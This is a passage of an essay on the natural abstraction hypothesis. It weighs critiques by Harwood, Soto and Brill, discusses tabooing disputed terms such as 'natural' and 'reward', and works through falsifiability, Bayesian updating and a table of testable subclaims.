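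Another reader objected to the pixel game itself because Harwood had not said what counts as nature. If nature is only the board, then none of his four abstractions is natural, because the halves, the rim and the middle square all come from the scoring rules. If nature includes the players, then whatever abstractions they use are part of it. The reader proposed putting A and B on the same board at once. A would then find that pixels it had turned black on the upper rim kept turning white again, and it would need the concept of a rim to predict this. The reader argued that, given enough ability to learn, each player will acquire the other's abstractions even though their goals differ, and considered this a clear counterexample to Harwood's claim that systems need similar goals to converge.

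This example is a counterexample to the claim as Harwood worded it. It also improves on the bee example, since A's own score depends on understanding B, so A does not have to value that understanding for its own sake. But the convergence comes from B's presence on the board. If A plays alone, it has no reason to think about rims.

The reader is also right about the game. If each pixel's colour is drawn independently at the start, one pixel carries no information about any other. The board therefore starts with no redundant information and no natural abstraction that covers more than a single pixel. The game shows that goals determine a system's abstractions when the world contains no natural ones, but it cannot show how much goals matter in the world the hypothesis describes, where things like gears and forests contain redundant information.

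The same reader's other examples show how this kind of defence can go too far. Different cultures have measured length in yards, cubits and stadia, so the metre is not a natural abstraction, but the reader says that distance is. That seems right, yet a defender who can move to a more general concept whenever two cultures disagree will nearly always find one they share. The reader does accept that some abstractions are not natural. For example, bees change their dance when food is more than a certain distance away, and that threshold may matter only to bees.

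### One molecule in a gas

Nine months before Harwood's essay, Martín Soto published *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a conversation in which he raised the argument about goals with Wentworth. He used Wentworth's favourite example, the gas in a box. Pressure is useful to us because we are large-scale patterns ourselves and so care about large-scale patterns. Soto asked whether it would still be useful to someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle.

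Wentworth said that pressure would still be a natural abstraction. His reasoning can be put in symbols. Let X be everything an observer measured about the gas at an early time, let Y be its complete state some time later, and let s(X) be the pressure, volume and temperature. Chaos has destroyed whatever else the measurements revealed, so

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | s(X)).

In words, someone who knows those three numbers predicts the later state about as well as someone who knows all the measurements. The position of one particle is a part of Y. If the summary is good enough for the whole of Y, it is good enough for any part:

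P(position | X) ≈ P(position | s(X)).

He allowed one loophole, for someone who cares about an extremely fine detail of the position, such as its tenth binary digit. No measurement helps that person, so their best summary is empty and they have no use for any abstraction of the gas.

Soto was not satisfied. The possible arrangements of the gas can be grouped by pressure, but someone who cares about a single particle wants them grouped by where that particle is. Because all the particles are interchangeable, the two groupings are more or less unrelated, and tracking the pressure doesn't help in finding the particle. The halves and the rim in Harwood's game are related in the same way.

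Wentworth replied that observers' instruments, which are never infinitely precise, determine which arrangements they can tell apart. Observers therefore cannot choose how the arrangements are sorted, only how much of what they observed to throw away.

Both are right, because they make different points about the summary. Wentworth shows that the three numbers are *sufficient*, meaning that adding more of the early measurements would not improve the prediction. Soto shows that they are not all *necessary*. Knowing where the walls of the box are is enough to guess where one particle will be, and the pressure adds practically nothing. An agent with only that goal would have no reason to learn about pressure, but it would not develop a rival abstraction either, because nothing else it could measure would help. In the pixel game, B has a working alternative to A's abstractions, whereas a strange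 goal in the gas can leave an agent without the usual concept but cannot give it a different one that works.

The gas is also a small example of the theorem that Harwood later asked for. An agent can want to control one particle over long periods, but with ordinary instruments it cannot succeed much better than chance. Harwood came across Soto's conversation only when his essay was nearly finished and does not make the connection.

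Soto then accepted that an agent cannot usefully track something that its observations do not reveal. He added that natural abstractions therefore depend on the observer, since an observer with different senses would have different observations to summarise, and that they might also depend on the observer's goals. Wentworth agreed with all of this. Wentworth's concession is larger than it may appear, because it means that pressure is a natural abstraction of the gas only for observers whose instruments are roughly like ours.

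Soto asked why this did not worry Wentworth, who hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems. A system might develop a goal involving a particular pattern of molecules, and its abstractions might shift to suit that goal until people could no longer understand them. Wentworth answered that general intelligence is useful for some goals. He compared pursuing them to playing a board game whose players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather resources and information and to build tools useful for almost anything. An agent in that position will learn many abstractions and become good at learning new ones. He claimed that people have this kind of general intelligence, that the AI systems worth worrying about will have it too, and that both can learn basically any natural abstraction when they need it.

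Soto restated the argument in terms of senses. People cannot see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera. Two agents that can both build such instruments will keep extending what they can observe, and their initial peculiarities will matter less over time. Soto found that expectation reasonable, though he wanted more quantitative arguments for it. He still thought it was not quite true that some basic statistical property of reality must make pressure useful to everyone.

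### Whether generality is enough

Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist who studies how AI systems form internal representations, raised the best objections to this line of argument. He wrote that the gas is a misleading example. It has exactly one natural abstraction, no useful levels between the single particle and the whole box, and indistinguishable particles, so almost every goal leads to the same three numbers. A realistic situation may have a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources will learn the few that serve its goals. Two general intelligences might both be *able* to adopt the same goals and learn the same abstractions, but they won't learn the same abstractions unless they actually adopt the same goals.

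Brill also thinks that Wentworth treated two abilities as one. A general intelligence may be able to form any natural abstraction by observing the world, but that does not mean it can understand an abstraction that another agent already uses. The abstraction may rest on many layers of simpler ones, all of which it would have to learn first, possibly without knowing the other agent's purpose in building them. People's own goals guide what they look for when they observe the world, but to understand someone else's concept they have to guess among a vast number of possible goals.

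His other objection concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Even if every capable agent learns natural abstractions in order to gather resources and build tools, an agent with a strange final goal will need extra abstractions to describe that goal. Brill doubts that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal. An AI system could still learn the concept if predicting human behaviour mattered enough to the system. He is less confident that humans could learn the concepts behind a machine's final goal, since that goal might have no compact description in human terms.

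None of these objections refutes Chan, Lang and Jenner's careful version of the hypothesis, which says that general systems *can* learn all the natural abstractions. But the objections weaken the inference that such systems *will use* them. If Brill is right, two systems could fully meet Wentworth's capability condition and share few concepts at any given time, without ever producing the kind of failure that Wentworth says would count against the hypothesis.

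### Can the capability condition be checked?

Wentworth had already used the condition with Soto, so he did not invent it to get around Harwood's examples. It is also reasonable, since nobody thinks a tarantula's concepts bear on what a superintelligence would think. But a defender could apply it after seeing the result. A machine might manage farms, trade on markets and repair engines as well as any person, yet have nothing that corresponds to the concept of a tree. Wentworth holds that full generality requires the ability to use practically all natural abstractions. Someone who treated this as the *definition* of generality could say that this machine is not fully general, and then no machine could count against the hypothesis.

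Researchers can prevent this by measuring capability without looking at concepts. They would choose a range of tasks, score each system on its results, and set a pass mark before anyone examines the systems' internals. The claim that general systems use natural abstractions could then turn out to be false. Wentworth's remarks to Soto suggest setting the pass mark at human performance. He counts people as general intelligences, so he cannot consistently dismiss a system that does as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

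The choice of tasks remains a problem, as Harwood's game shows. There are 2^36, or about 69 billion, scoring rules that give each pixel a target colour. Suppose a general-purpose agent has to be ready for any of them and learns which one applies only near the end. It can compare each pixel with its target and flip the wrong ones, which works for every rule and requires no concept of halves or rims. Two such agents could easily share all their abstractions, whereas A and B share hardly any. This supports Wentworth, because generality removes differences that came from narrow goals. But if every rule in the test coloured whole rows, "row" would be a useful abstraction for every agent that did well, and it would look natural only because of the choice of tasks.

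General-purpose capability therefore means little until somebody says which purposes count and how much weight each one has. Soto made a similar point to a reader who thought that natural abstractions were the parts of the world with the most far-reaching effects. He argued that if one counts every mathematically possible way of dividing up the world, no abstraction affects more of them than any other, so one can single out pressure only by caring about some effects more than others.

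Wentworth would presumably reply that the world provides the weights, since agents can use energy, materials and information whatever they ultimately want. A reader of Harwood's essay described the environment as having a small number of levers that control a lot of what happens in the long run, so any agent with long-term goals will want to control them. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to expect general systems to agree, but it is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence. It fails on the pixel board, where each flip changes one pixel and nothing else.

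If a test used only human tasks and a system that had learned them had human concepts, Harwood could say, in line with the original thesis, that the tasks had made the system similar to people. A convincing test would need systems that had developed under very different pressures and then did well on tasks that neither side had picked to suit its case. Harwood would find it hard to explain why such systems converged on similar abstractions. If they did well but used unrelated abstractions, that would be the result that Wentworth says would falsify the hypothesis.

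He has not proposed a set of tasks or a pass mark. His answer about senses makes a pass mark harder to set, because he requires more capability the more the systems differ, but does not say how much more. Until somebody fixes the tasks and the pass mark in advance, a defender can still use the capability condition to dismiss an awkward result. His prediction that weaker agents' abstractions come from a discrete set does not have this problem, because researchers can look for exceptions in systems that nobody would call general, without first agreeing on how capable those systems are.

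## The proposal to stop using the name

In a single sentence of his exchange with Hallgren below *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood proposed that they "taboo" the name and discuss what they thought was true about the world. He had complained that people granted his point about convergence but did not count it against the hypothesis. To show that he had not made up the convergence claim, he had quoted three well-known statements of the hypothesis, all of which include it.

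Hallgren said which evidence would count but kept the name, using its abbreviation three times. In his clearest sentence, which does not use the name, he claimed that certain mathematical axioms lead to convergence and that those axioms apply to AI systems. This claim is narrower than the one Harwood was attacking, which was about a wide variety of minds. Harwood's examples count against it only if the systems in them satisfy the axioms, which Hallgren did not list.

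### How to bar a word

Harwood took the verb from Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), which is named after a party game. In the game, a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using "baseball", "bat", "hit" or "pitch". Yudkowsky recommends doing the same with any word that causes trouble in an argument.

His main example is the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and Barry has to say that it causes no auditory experience. Each can accept the other's statement, so they no longer disagree. If they then disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could stop using that term too and talk about pressure waves in a material.

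The method can also uncover a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. If they had to say what they expected without using the term, they might describe very different things. Similarly, two people could both accept the natural abstraction hypothesis while one expects machines to share our concept of rotation speed and the other expects them to share our concept of kindness.

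Yudkowsky also bans short synonyms and new words coined to replace the old one. Speakers have to describe what they would observe and what mechanism would produce it. In Harwood's case, a defender could not switch from "natural abstractions" to "convergent concepts", but would have to say which systems will have which concepts and how anyone could tell.

### Chalmers's version and its limit

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers worked out a similar procedure in more detail and called it the method of elimination. He counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To test for this, they stop using the expression and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. The sentence doesn't have to define the expression, but settling it should settle at least part of the original dispute. The dispute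 was at least partly about the world if they find such a sentence, and probably verbal if they can't.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife. In a dispute about whether Pluto is a planet, both sides may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else in its neighbourhood, so without the word "planet" they may have nothing left to disagree about except how astronomers should use the word.

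When two people define a term differently, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own label and asking what they still disagree about. The word "natural" in this debate is a good candidate for this treatment. In one online exchange, a participant pointed out that a natural abstraction could mean one that is useful to many kinds of agents, or one that certain tasks are impossible without. The reply was that it meant something in between, an abstraction that local selection pressures will reliably produce. A molecule-by-molecule simulation can predict how a gas behaves without using pressure, so pressure is not indispensable for that task. But this is not evidence against the claim that pressure is useful to many agents, or that training and evolution tend to produce the concept.

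If someone agrees with all of this but still asks which of the three is *really* a natural abstraction, Chalmers thinks they are asking only about usage. The answer may matter to people who study language, but it doesn't change what anyone should expect from gases or machines.

The method has a limit, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only descriptive word were "tall", speakers who barred it could not state their disagreements about height, though the disagreements would be real. He thinks something similar happens in English with a few very basic concepts. People can agree on every physical fact about a mouse and still disagree about whether it is conscious, or agree on every non-moral fact about an action and still disagree about whether someone ought to do it. If they bar "conscious" or "ought", they have only near-synonyms left. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock,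 and says people can rarely claim to have reached one.

The natural abstraction hypothesis does not look like such a case, because its defenders can describe what they expect in terms of predictions, the amount of computation required, and the contents of trained networks. The hardest word to replace is probably "same", as in "the same concept", but people have proposed alternatives, such as the length of a translation between two systems' concepts. If Harwood and a defender stopped using the name and could find nothing to disagree about, that would be good evidence that they had been arguing about words.

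### Trouble with other words in alignment

Alignment researchers have had this problem before with the name of their own field. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the writer Roko complained that some people use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, whether good or bad, while others use it to mean giving the system good goals. Respondents to his informal Twitter polls split fairly evenly between the two meanings. Two people could therefore agree about every technical result and still disagree about whether researchers are close to solving alignment.

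Roko wanted to replace the word "alignment" with "aimability" and "goalcraft". This breaks Yudkowsky's rule against coining replacements, though it fits Chalmers's advice to label rival definitions separately. It also shows why Yudkowsky has the rule, because one of the first replies to Roko proposed another pair of terms, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment, which divided the concept differently.

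"Consequentialist" has caused similar confusion, because philosophers use it for an ethical theory and some alignment researchers use it for any system that chooses actions by their results. One participant in a discussion of the word guessed that researchers working on long-term alignment would broadly agree if they stopped using it, but nobody in the discussion tried this.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks bad terminology has done serious damage. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he draws on an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. One of Turner's own examples is "reward", the standard term for the signal that reinforcement learning uses to adjust a system's behaviour.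 People may take the word to mean that the system wants the signal, but training can change a system without making it want the signal. Turner estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours because of such "word games".

The discussion under his essay includes an attempt to do without a disputed word. Turner said that Ajeya Cotra's argument about the dangers of advanced AI relied heavily on the word "reward". Without it, he thought, she would find it harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that a system might learn. Another researcher replied that the argument would be just as good if "reward" were replaced throughout with a phrase meaning "whatever led to reinforcement during training". They did not reach agreement, but the substitution gave them a better question, which was why a system would come to pursue whatever had led to reinforcement.

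Turner's warning applies to the word "natural", though he doesn't discuss it. The word suggests both that an abstraction belongs to the world and that minds will pick it up without special effort. Harwood objected to the second suggestion when he asked people to stop saying that minds "naturally converge". The term "natural latent" has the same problem. A natural latent is defined as a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered from the parts separately, and this definition doesn't mention minds. If Wentworth had called such a variable G0034, it would be obvious that "capable minds think in terms of G0034s" is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

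### What the name is good for

Several readers thought that Turner was criticising the wrong thing. One of them uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, as statisticians do, and did not want to have to prove this every time. This reader recommended criticising bad arguments when they appear and otherwise assuming that people know what they mean. Another reader thought the difficulty was real. When a word is ambiguous, this reader tries to keep both the speaker's likely meaning and their own in mind until one of them makes the argument fail. This takes a lot of working memory, so a tired listener can ask for a typical example instead. In the debate about natural abstractions, an example would often be enough, because a defender who names one concept that a capable machine will have, and describes a machine that ought to have it, has told a critic most of what they need to know.

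The best-known defence of imprecise words in this community is Alicorn's *Expressive Vocabulary* (2018), which argues that nobody should take a word away from other people without offering a suitable replacement. When someone refuses a dip because it is "full of chemicals", a pedant may answer that everything is made of chemicals. Alicorn points out that the pedant knows what the speaker meant and that English has no better word for it. "Toxins" is too narrow, and "additives" would include sugar. She argues that a suitable replacement has to be at least as good as the original in every way that matters to the person using it, including length and sound.

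"Natural abstraction" would be hard to replace by that standard. "A summary that many different minds would come to use" is accurate enough, but it is too long to keep repeating in conversation. But Alicorn is mainly criticising people who pretend not to understand, and Harwood was still unsure what the hypothesis's defenders meant after writing a long essay about it. He also suggested only that dropping the name might be useful for the rest of a discussion, not that people should give it up permanently. One of Alicorn's readers wanted to exempt words that *always* force the listener to ask for a definition, and Harwood could say that "natural abstraction" had become one of them.

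Another of her readers complained about the word "natural" as people apply it to food. Raw leaves are natural and an industrial sweetener is not, but the reader saw no sensible place to draw the line. Alicorn answered that "loud" and "cold" have no sharp boundaries either, and people use them easily because they point in a direction. This is a good defence of much ordinary talk about natural abstractions, but it helps less with the claim that they form a discrete set, which requires fairly sharp boundaries. One reader of Harwood's essay had assumed that naturalness was a matter of degree, depending on how easy an abstraction is to use, and called the version with clear steps between easy-to-use and hard-to-use abstractions the "Strong" hypothesis. Two people could both use "natural" for years without noticing that they disagreed about whether those steps exist.

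The history of mathematics and biology also gives some reason for patience with undefined terms. Mathematicians calculated with limits and derivatives for well over a century before anyone defined a limit precisely, and biologists studied genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. Both fields would have lost a great deal if they had avoided these words until someone could define them. Chalmers agrees that defining a limit was real progress. He explains that mathematicians use the concept for many purposes, such as characterising continuous functions, and the definition specified what kind of thing could serve those purposes.

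This defence works for a vague term that has already proved useful. Early calculus gave correct answers to problems in physics long before its foundations were secure. The theory of natural abstractions has produced some theorems, but its main practical trial, the image editor, did not work well. Wentworth may still be right that the useful results will come later, but he can't yet use them to defend the vocabulary.

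Removing the name would also leave the other vague words in the hypothesis. A summary by Wentworth, hosted by the Topos Institute, depends on "most human concepts", a "wide range" of architectures and "approximately" the same concepts. Chalmers's advice would be to repeat the procedure on these words. Someone would have to replace "wide range" with a list of systems and "approximately" with an amount of error. This is much more work than dropping a name, but it is the step that would make the claims testable.

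There is even a case for adding words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises research by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos, Been Kim and others, who argue that existing human languages can't adequately describe what AI models have learned. They want to coin new words for machine concepts and use them in conversation with the models. If they are right, a rule that allows only familiar words could make unfamiliar concepts look more human than they are. Yudkowsky's rule against new words addresses the opposite danger, that a label will make people think they understand something when they don't.

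Finally, a shared name can make a research programme easier to follow as its claims change. Wentworth has weakened his claim about human concepts since 2021 and replaced one formal account of abstraction with another, but newcomers can still find the work under one heading. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page lists Harwood's critical essay alongside work that develops the theory. Without a common name, supporters might never have read his criticism. But keeping the name also makes it easy to lose track of failures. If researchers abandon one of the claims under it, readers may not notice that the hypothesis they now accept is weaker than the one that first interested them.

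### Keeping the name and numbering the claims

With Chan, Lang and Jenner's list of subclaims, people can keep using the name as long as they say which subclaim they mean. This would have helped in Harwood's conversations. Someone who agrees "obviously" that many systems do not converge may mean that the systems use different subsets of a common pool of abstractions, which claim 1a allows. To refute claim 1a, Harwood would need a system whose abstractions came from outside that pool. If the other person then brought up redundant information, both would see that the subject had changed to claim 2.

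Numbering the claims is less disruptive than banning the name, because researchers can keep it as a convenient phrase and as the programme's heading. It also lets them publicly report evidence against one claim, such as discreteness, without having to decide whether the whole hypothesis is false. Chalmers would say that once everybody agreed about each numbered claim, whether "the hypothesis" had survived would be a question about words, like whether Pluto is a planet.

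But a list helps only when it contains what people believe, and Hallgren's claim about axioms is not on this one. If Harwood had asked him to choose a number, he might have chosen 1a or 1d, and Harwood would have gone on arguing against something Hallgren didn't believe. Asking him to do without the name is more likely to bring out a belief that nobody has listed yet. So it makes sense to start a confused conversation by asking people not to use the name, and to use the numbers once both people have found their claims on the list or added them.

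### Yudkowsky's alien minds

Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky is a good case to try this on, because Yudkowsky seems to be on both sides of it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth supports his guess that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis by quoting an item from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. The item calls AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and adds that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, would probably not translate well into human thinking even if people could read them. Yet in his 2024 reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky allows that a system could have thoughts about electrons even though it may have no notion of "easy to understand".

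A reader of Harwood's essay noticed the tension and suggested that Yudkowsky partly accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis and also accepts an "Artificial Abstraction Hypothesis", that some abstractions are not natural. The second label doesn't help much, because nearly everyone could accept that some abstractions are natural and some are not, and still disagree about which ones a machine will have.

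If we stop using "natural abstraction", "alien" and similar terms, the 2022 statement becomes a prediction that researchers who could read everything inside an AI system would find very little that they could express in human terms. The 2024 statement becomes a prediction that they may well find something that tracks electrons, but will find poorer matches for human ideas about actions and what one can do with things. It also predicts that the matches will be poorest for ideas whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them, and that some of those ideas will have no counterpart. Yudkowsky suggests that instead of classing problems as "easy to understand", a machine might sort them by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

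The two predictions conflict about electrons if taken literally, unless the first was meant only for systems like GPT-3. Either way, the second is more useful, because people can use it to tell where to expect matches and where not to.

Wentworth expects that most human concepts will have a faithful counterpart in a highly capable system, and that specifying the counterpart will not take an enormous amount of information. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right instead, in which case he would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable. His simplified argument for that probability assumes that human concepts cannot be translated into the machine's terms at all, which is a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky makes in his reply. Wentworth acknowledges the simplification and says the realistic worry is that a translation is possible but very long.

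Much of the disagreement disappears without the name. Wentworth and Yudkowsky can agree about electrons, and even about "easy to understand", because Wentworth's "most" allows exceptions. A machine with a concept of "easy to understand" might be tracking how much effort a text takes human readers, or how much effort something takes the machine itself. Yudkowsky doubts that a machine would have the concept because, he argues, easiness is not in the environment. That is a reason to doubt that it would track its own effort, but not that it would track human readers' effort, since human readers are part of its environment. One commenter similarly argued that a system that has to predict people efficiently will probably represent what they want, because predicting people takes little computation if they are treated as pursuing goals. The commenter did not think this would make the system want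 the same things.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can reliably make a system pursue what its builders intend, even when it has the right concepts. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to do this either. He has more hope for techniques like finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a new target. They apparently agree on this point, which is separate from the natural abstraction hypothesis.

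The remaining disagreement is about the things people care about. Wentworth thinks these are natural abstractions, although he is undecided about human values themselves. Yudkowsky says that human values, and the willingness to accept correction that he would want in an AI system, depend heavily on the minds that have them. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people care about many of their own states, such as happiness, pain and control over their future. If Wentworth is right, a capable system should contain a reasonably compact representation of human pain. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the system is much more likely to have a representation that only partly matches the human concept, or several that a person would never group together.

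A test of this difference would have to use concepts like pain, since both men can expect a match for electrons. It would also require deciding in advance which concepts depend on the mind that holds them, which may not be easy. When a reader asked for examples, another person offered "easy to understand" and "appealing" as concepts that depend on the mind, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't. Another reader objected to "marriage", because a Catholic priest and a secular neighbour can disagree about whether a couple whose marriage the Church has annulled were ever married.

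Pain also comes close to Chalmers's limit, because if Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine could grasp what pain feels like, they might find no simpler words to continue the discussion in. But their predictions about what is inside the machine do not depend on resolving that disagreement. Without settling what pain is, researchers can check whether some variable in a network rises and falls with people's pain across situations outside its training data.

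## What would count against each part of the claim

Harwood noticed that a defender who relies on the words "there exist" can accept all of his counterexamples. The defender is then claiming only that some abstraction is natural, and no finite list of failures can refute that.

Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be refutable, used this feature of existence statements to argue against a rival rule, that a claim is meaningful if someone could in principle verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that this rule would count "unicorns exist" as scientific. But no search could show that statement to be false, because there might be a unicorn somewhere nobody has looked. "There is a unicorn in this zoo" can be refuted by checking every cage. Similarly, "tree is a natural abstraction" could be shown to be false because it names a specific candidate.

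*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes a similar problem with the idea that AI systems become more intelligent as developers train them with more computation. In the weak version, a model's test error falls along a power law, with an exponent that early studies put between about −0.07 and −0.35. This version would be false if the curve flattened. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Its supporters do not specify which abilities will appear or when, so they can always wait for a larger model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask them to name the abilities in advance, and find the weak version uninteresting by itself. Similarly, few people would argue about natural abstractions if the only claim were that the world can be summarised.

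### Most of what?

Other versions use "most" instead of "there exist". Evidence can refute a claim about most cognitive systems only once someone specifies which systems count. One reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's review could not tell which were meant, and wrote that if defenders mean animal brains and artificial neural networks, they should say so. Until they do, anyone who finds two systems that fail to share an abstraction they ought to share can dismiss the finding with "well the hypothesis is only most".

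Another reader answered that the relevant class is observers who get redundant information in a similar way. That is a large concession, because it brings back the condition that observers have similar senses, which Wentworth had rejected in his reply to Harwood.

Wentworth's own candidate is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A selection pressure is local if it improves a system through small changes to what is already there. Natural selection works this way, as does gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small adjustments. A distributed system spreads its work over many parts. Brains and trained networks qualify, but a lookup table that a programmer typed in does not. In 2021 Wentworth had said only that the class had something to do with limited computation and with evolution in a broad sense. The newer wording is better because people can decide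 whether a system belongs to the class without examining its concepts.

"Most" also needs a way of weighting the members. There are endlessly many possible neural networks, and a majority of an infinite collection has no meaning until somebody says how to draw from it. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a tentative reply to one of the hypothesis's critics, contains a proposal. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* would weight learning algorithms according to how efficiently they learn to predict our universe, where an efficient learner is one that needs little data, time and memory. (The text makes the weights *inversely* proportional to efficiency, which would favour the worst learners and is presumably a slip.)

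Given a population and a sampling rule, "most" is an ordinary statistical claim. Suppose researchers drew 20 systems at random and found the concept of a tree in only 5. If exactly half the population had the concept, a result that low would occur about 2% of the time, and less often if more than half had it. But the systems available to study today are nothing like a random sample, because animals share ancestors, and AI companies copy each other's designs and train on much the same text.

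### Where to put the blame

Even a well-specified claim can only be tested together with other assumptions. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and W. V. O. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. Quine argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

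The prediction that researchers will find a concept of trees in a particular network follows from the natural abstraction hypothesis only with five auxiliary assumptions. Trees must matter in the training data, training must have gone on long enough, and the network must be capable enough to belong to the population. The search method must also be able to detect the concept, and the researchers must have the right test for "tree". If the search fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone cannot identify which.

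Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, rejected the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where such a planet had to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it.

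The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that a good repair to a theory leads to new predictions, at least some of which succeed, while a bad one only protects the theory from the failure that prompted it. "The network had too little training" is a good repair if the defender predicts that the concept will appear after ten times as much training, and it does. "The search missed it" is a good repair if a better search finds the concept in the same network but not in a network that has never been shown a tree. The second condition matters because a flexible enough search can find almost anything.

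Some of Wentworth's revisions do badly on this test. When he weakened his claim about human concepts from "exactly" to "for the most part", he ruled out less and predicted nothing new. The weaker claim may well be true, but readers could easily miss the change. The definition on LessWrong's page about the hypothesis still had "exactly" in October 2022. His capability condition does better because it adds a falsifiable prediction that differences in senses and goals should matter less as systems become more capable.

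### What an excuse costs

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and is waiting for the result of a test on two systems. If the hypothesis is true, the systems have a 0.1 chance of failing to converge. If it is false, the chance is 0.5. They fail to converge, so by Bayes' rule the probability becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32.

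Now suppose the person has a stock of excuses and says that a failure was 0.4 likely even if the hypothesis is true. The same result then gives

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.28 / 0.43 ≈ 0.65.

The difference grows with each failure. Three independent failures would lower the first person's credence from 0.7 to about 0.02 and the second's to about 0.54.

Explaining away a failure also makes a success weaker evidence. Anyone who gives failure a probability of 0.4 must give success a probability of 0.6. A success would therefore raise the second person's probability from 0.7 to only about 0.74, compared with about 0.81 for the first person.

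A figure of 0.4 is sometimes justified. Suppose a search method misses a third of the shared abstractions that exist but never reports one that doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a negative report is 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4. But the method also misses a third of them if the hypothesis is false, so the 0.5 has to rise too, to about 0.67. The probability of the hypothesis after a negative report is then about 0.58. A positive report is as strong evidence as before, because the method never invents a match. The second person changed only the first number, which assumes that the method is unreliable only if the hypothesis is true.

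### The claims one by one

The table covers the claims on Chan, Lang and Jenner's list. Names in brackets show who proposed a criterion. An asterisk marks a criterion that follows from the wording of the claim but that nobody in the debate seems to have stated.

| Claim | Prediction | Would count against it | Would not count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. The universe abstracts well | For most physical systems, a few numbers carry nearly everything that matters far away | In most ordinary systems, the count of numbers grows in step with the size of the system* | A summary that occasionally breaks down (Chan, Lang and Jenner); a single system with no short summary, such as a disk full of random data* |
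| 1a. One pool | Different systems keep information from the same small pool | AI systems represent reality in unrelated ways (Hallgren); a capable system relies on information that all the others discard* | Two systems use different parts of the pool (Chan, Lang and Jenner) |
| 1b. Discreteness | The abstractions in use fall into separate groups with gaps between them | Agents use a continuum of abstractions (Wentworth) | Slight blurring within a group (Chan, Lang and Jenner); two people who define a word differently (Wentworth) |
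| 1c. General systems can learn them all | A general system picks up a natural abstraction soon after it becomes relevant | Highly capable systems with different goals do not converge (Wentworth); someone uses a laptop every day and never forms the concept (Harwood) | The system has not met the thing yet, or the concept is too big for it (Chan, Lang and Jenner) |
| 1d. People and trained models use them | Everyday human concepts and the concepts in trained models both come from the pool | A capable model trained on everyday scenes has no counterpart for most everyday objects* | A natural abstraction that no person uses (Chan, Lang and Jenner) |
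| 2. Redundancy | An observer can recover any natural abstraction from many separate parts of the world | Capable minds share a concept that separate parts of the world do not each carry* | A redundant quantity that no mind uses (Chan, Lang and Jenner) |

The laptop case would count against claim 1c for one concept only. To threaten the claim as a whole, critics would need a good number of such cases, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

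Whenever a system turns out to use an unexpected quantity, a defender of claim 1a can add it to the pool. The claim has content only if something fixes the pool in advance, and claim 2 is the only one listed that could do that. Someone who drops claim 2's mathematics of redundant information as a detail therefore loses the best protection against expanding the pool to fit the data.

Definitions are weak evidence about claim 1b because Wentworth treats them as rough stand-ins for concepts. American law used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height, but aeroplanes made this unworkable and the law changed. A reader of the 2021 essay took this to show that people reshape their concepts to suit their purposes. Wentworth thought the concept had stayed the same and that people are bad at putting their concepts into words. He may be right, but then researchers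 cannot infer a person's concepts from a dictionary or a statute and need some other way to measure them.

### Testing for gaps

Discreteness is the most promising claim to test, since Wentworth applies it to weak agents as well as strong ones. In the earlier gear example, one system tracks rotation speed ω and temperature T separately and its rival tracks mixtures ω^α · T^β. The logarithm of a mixture is

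α log ω + β log T,

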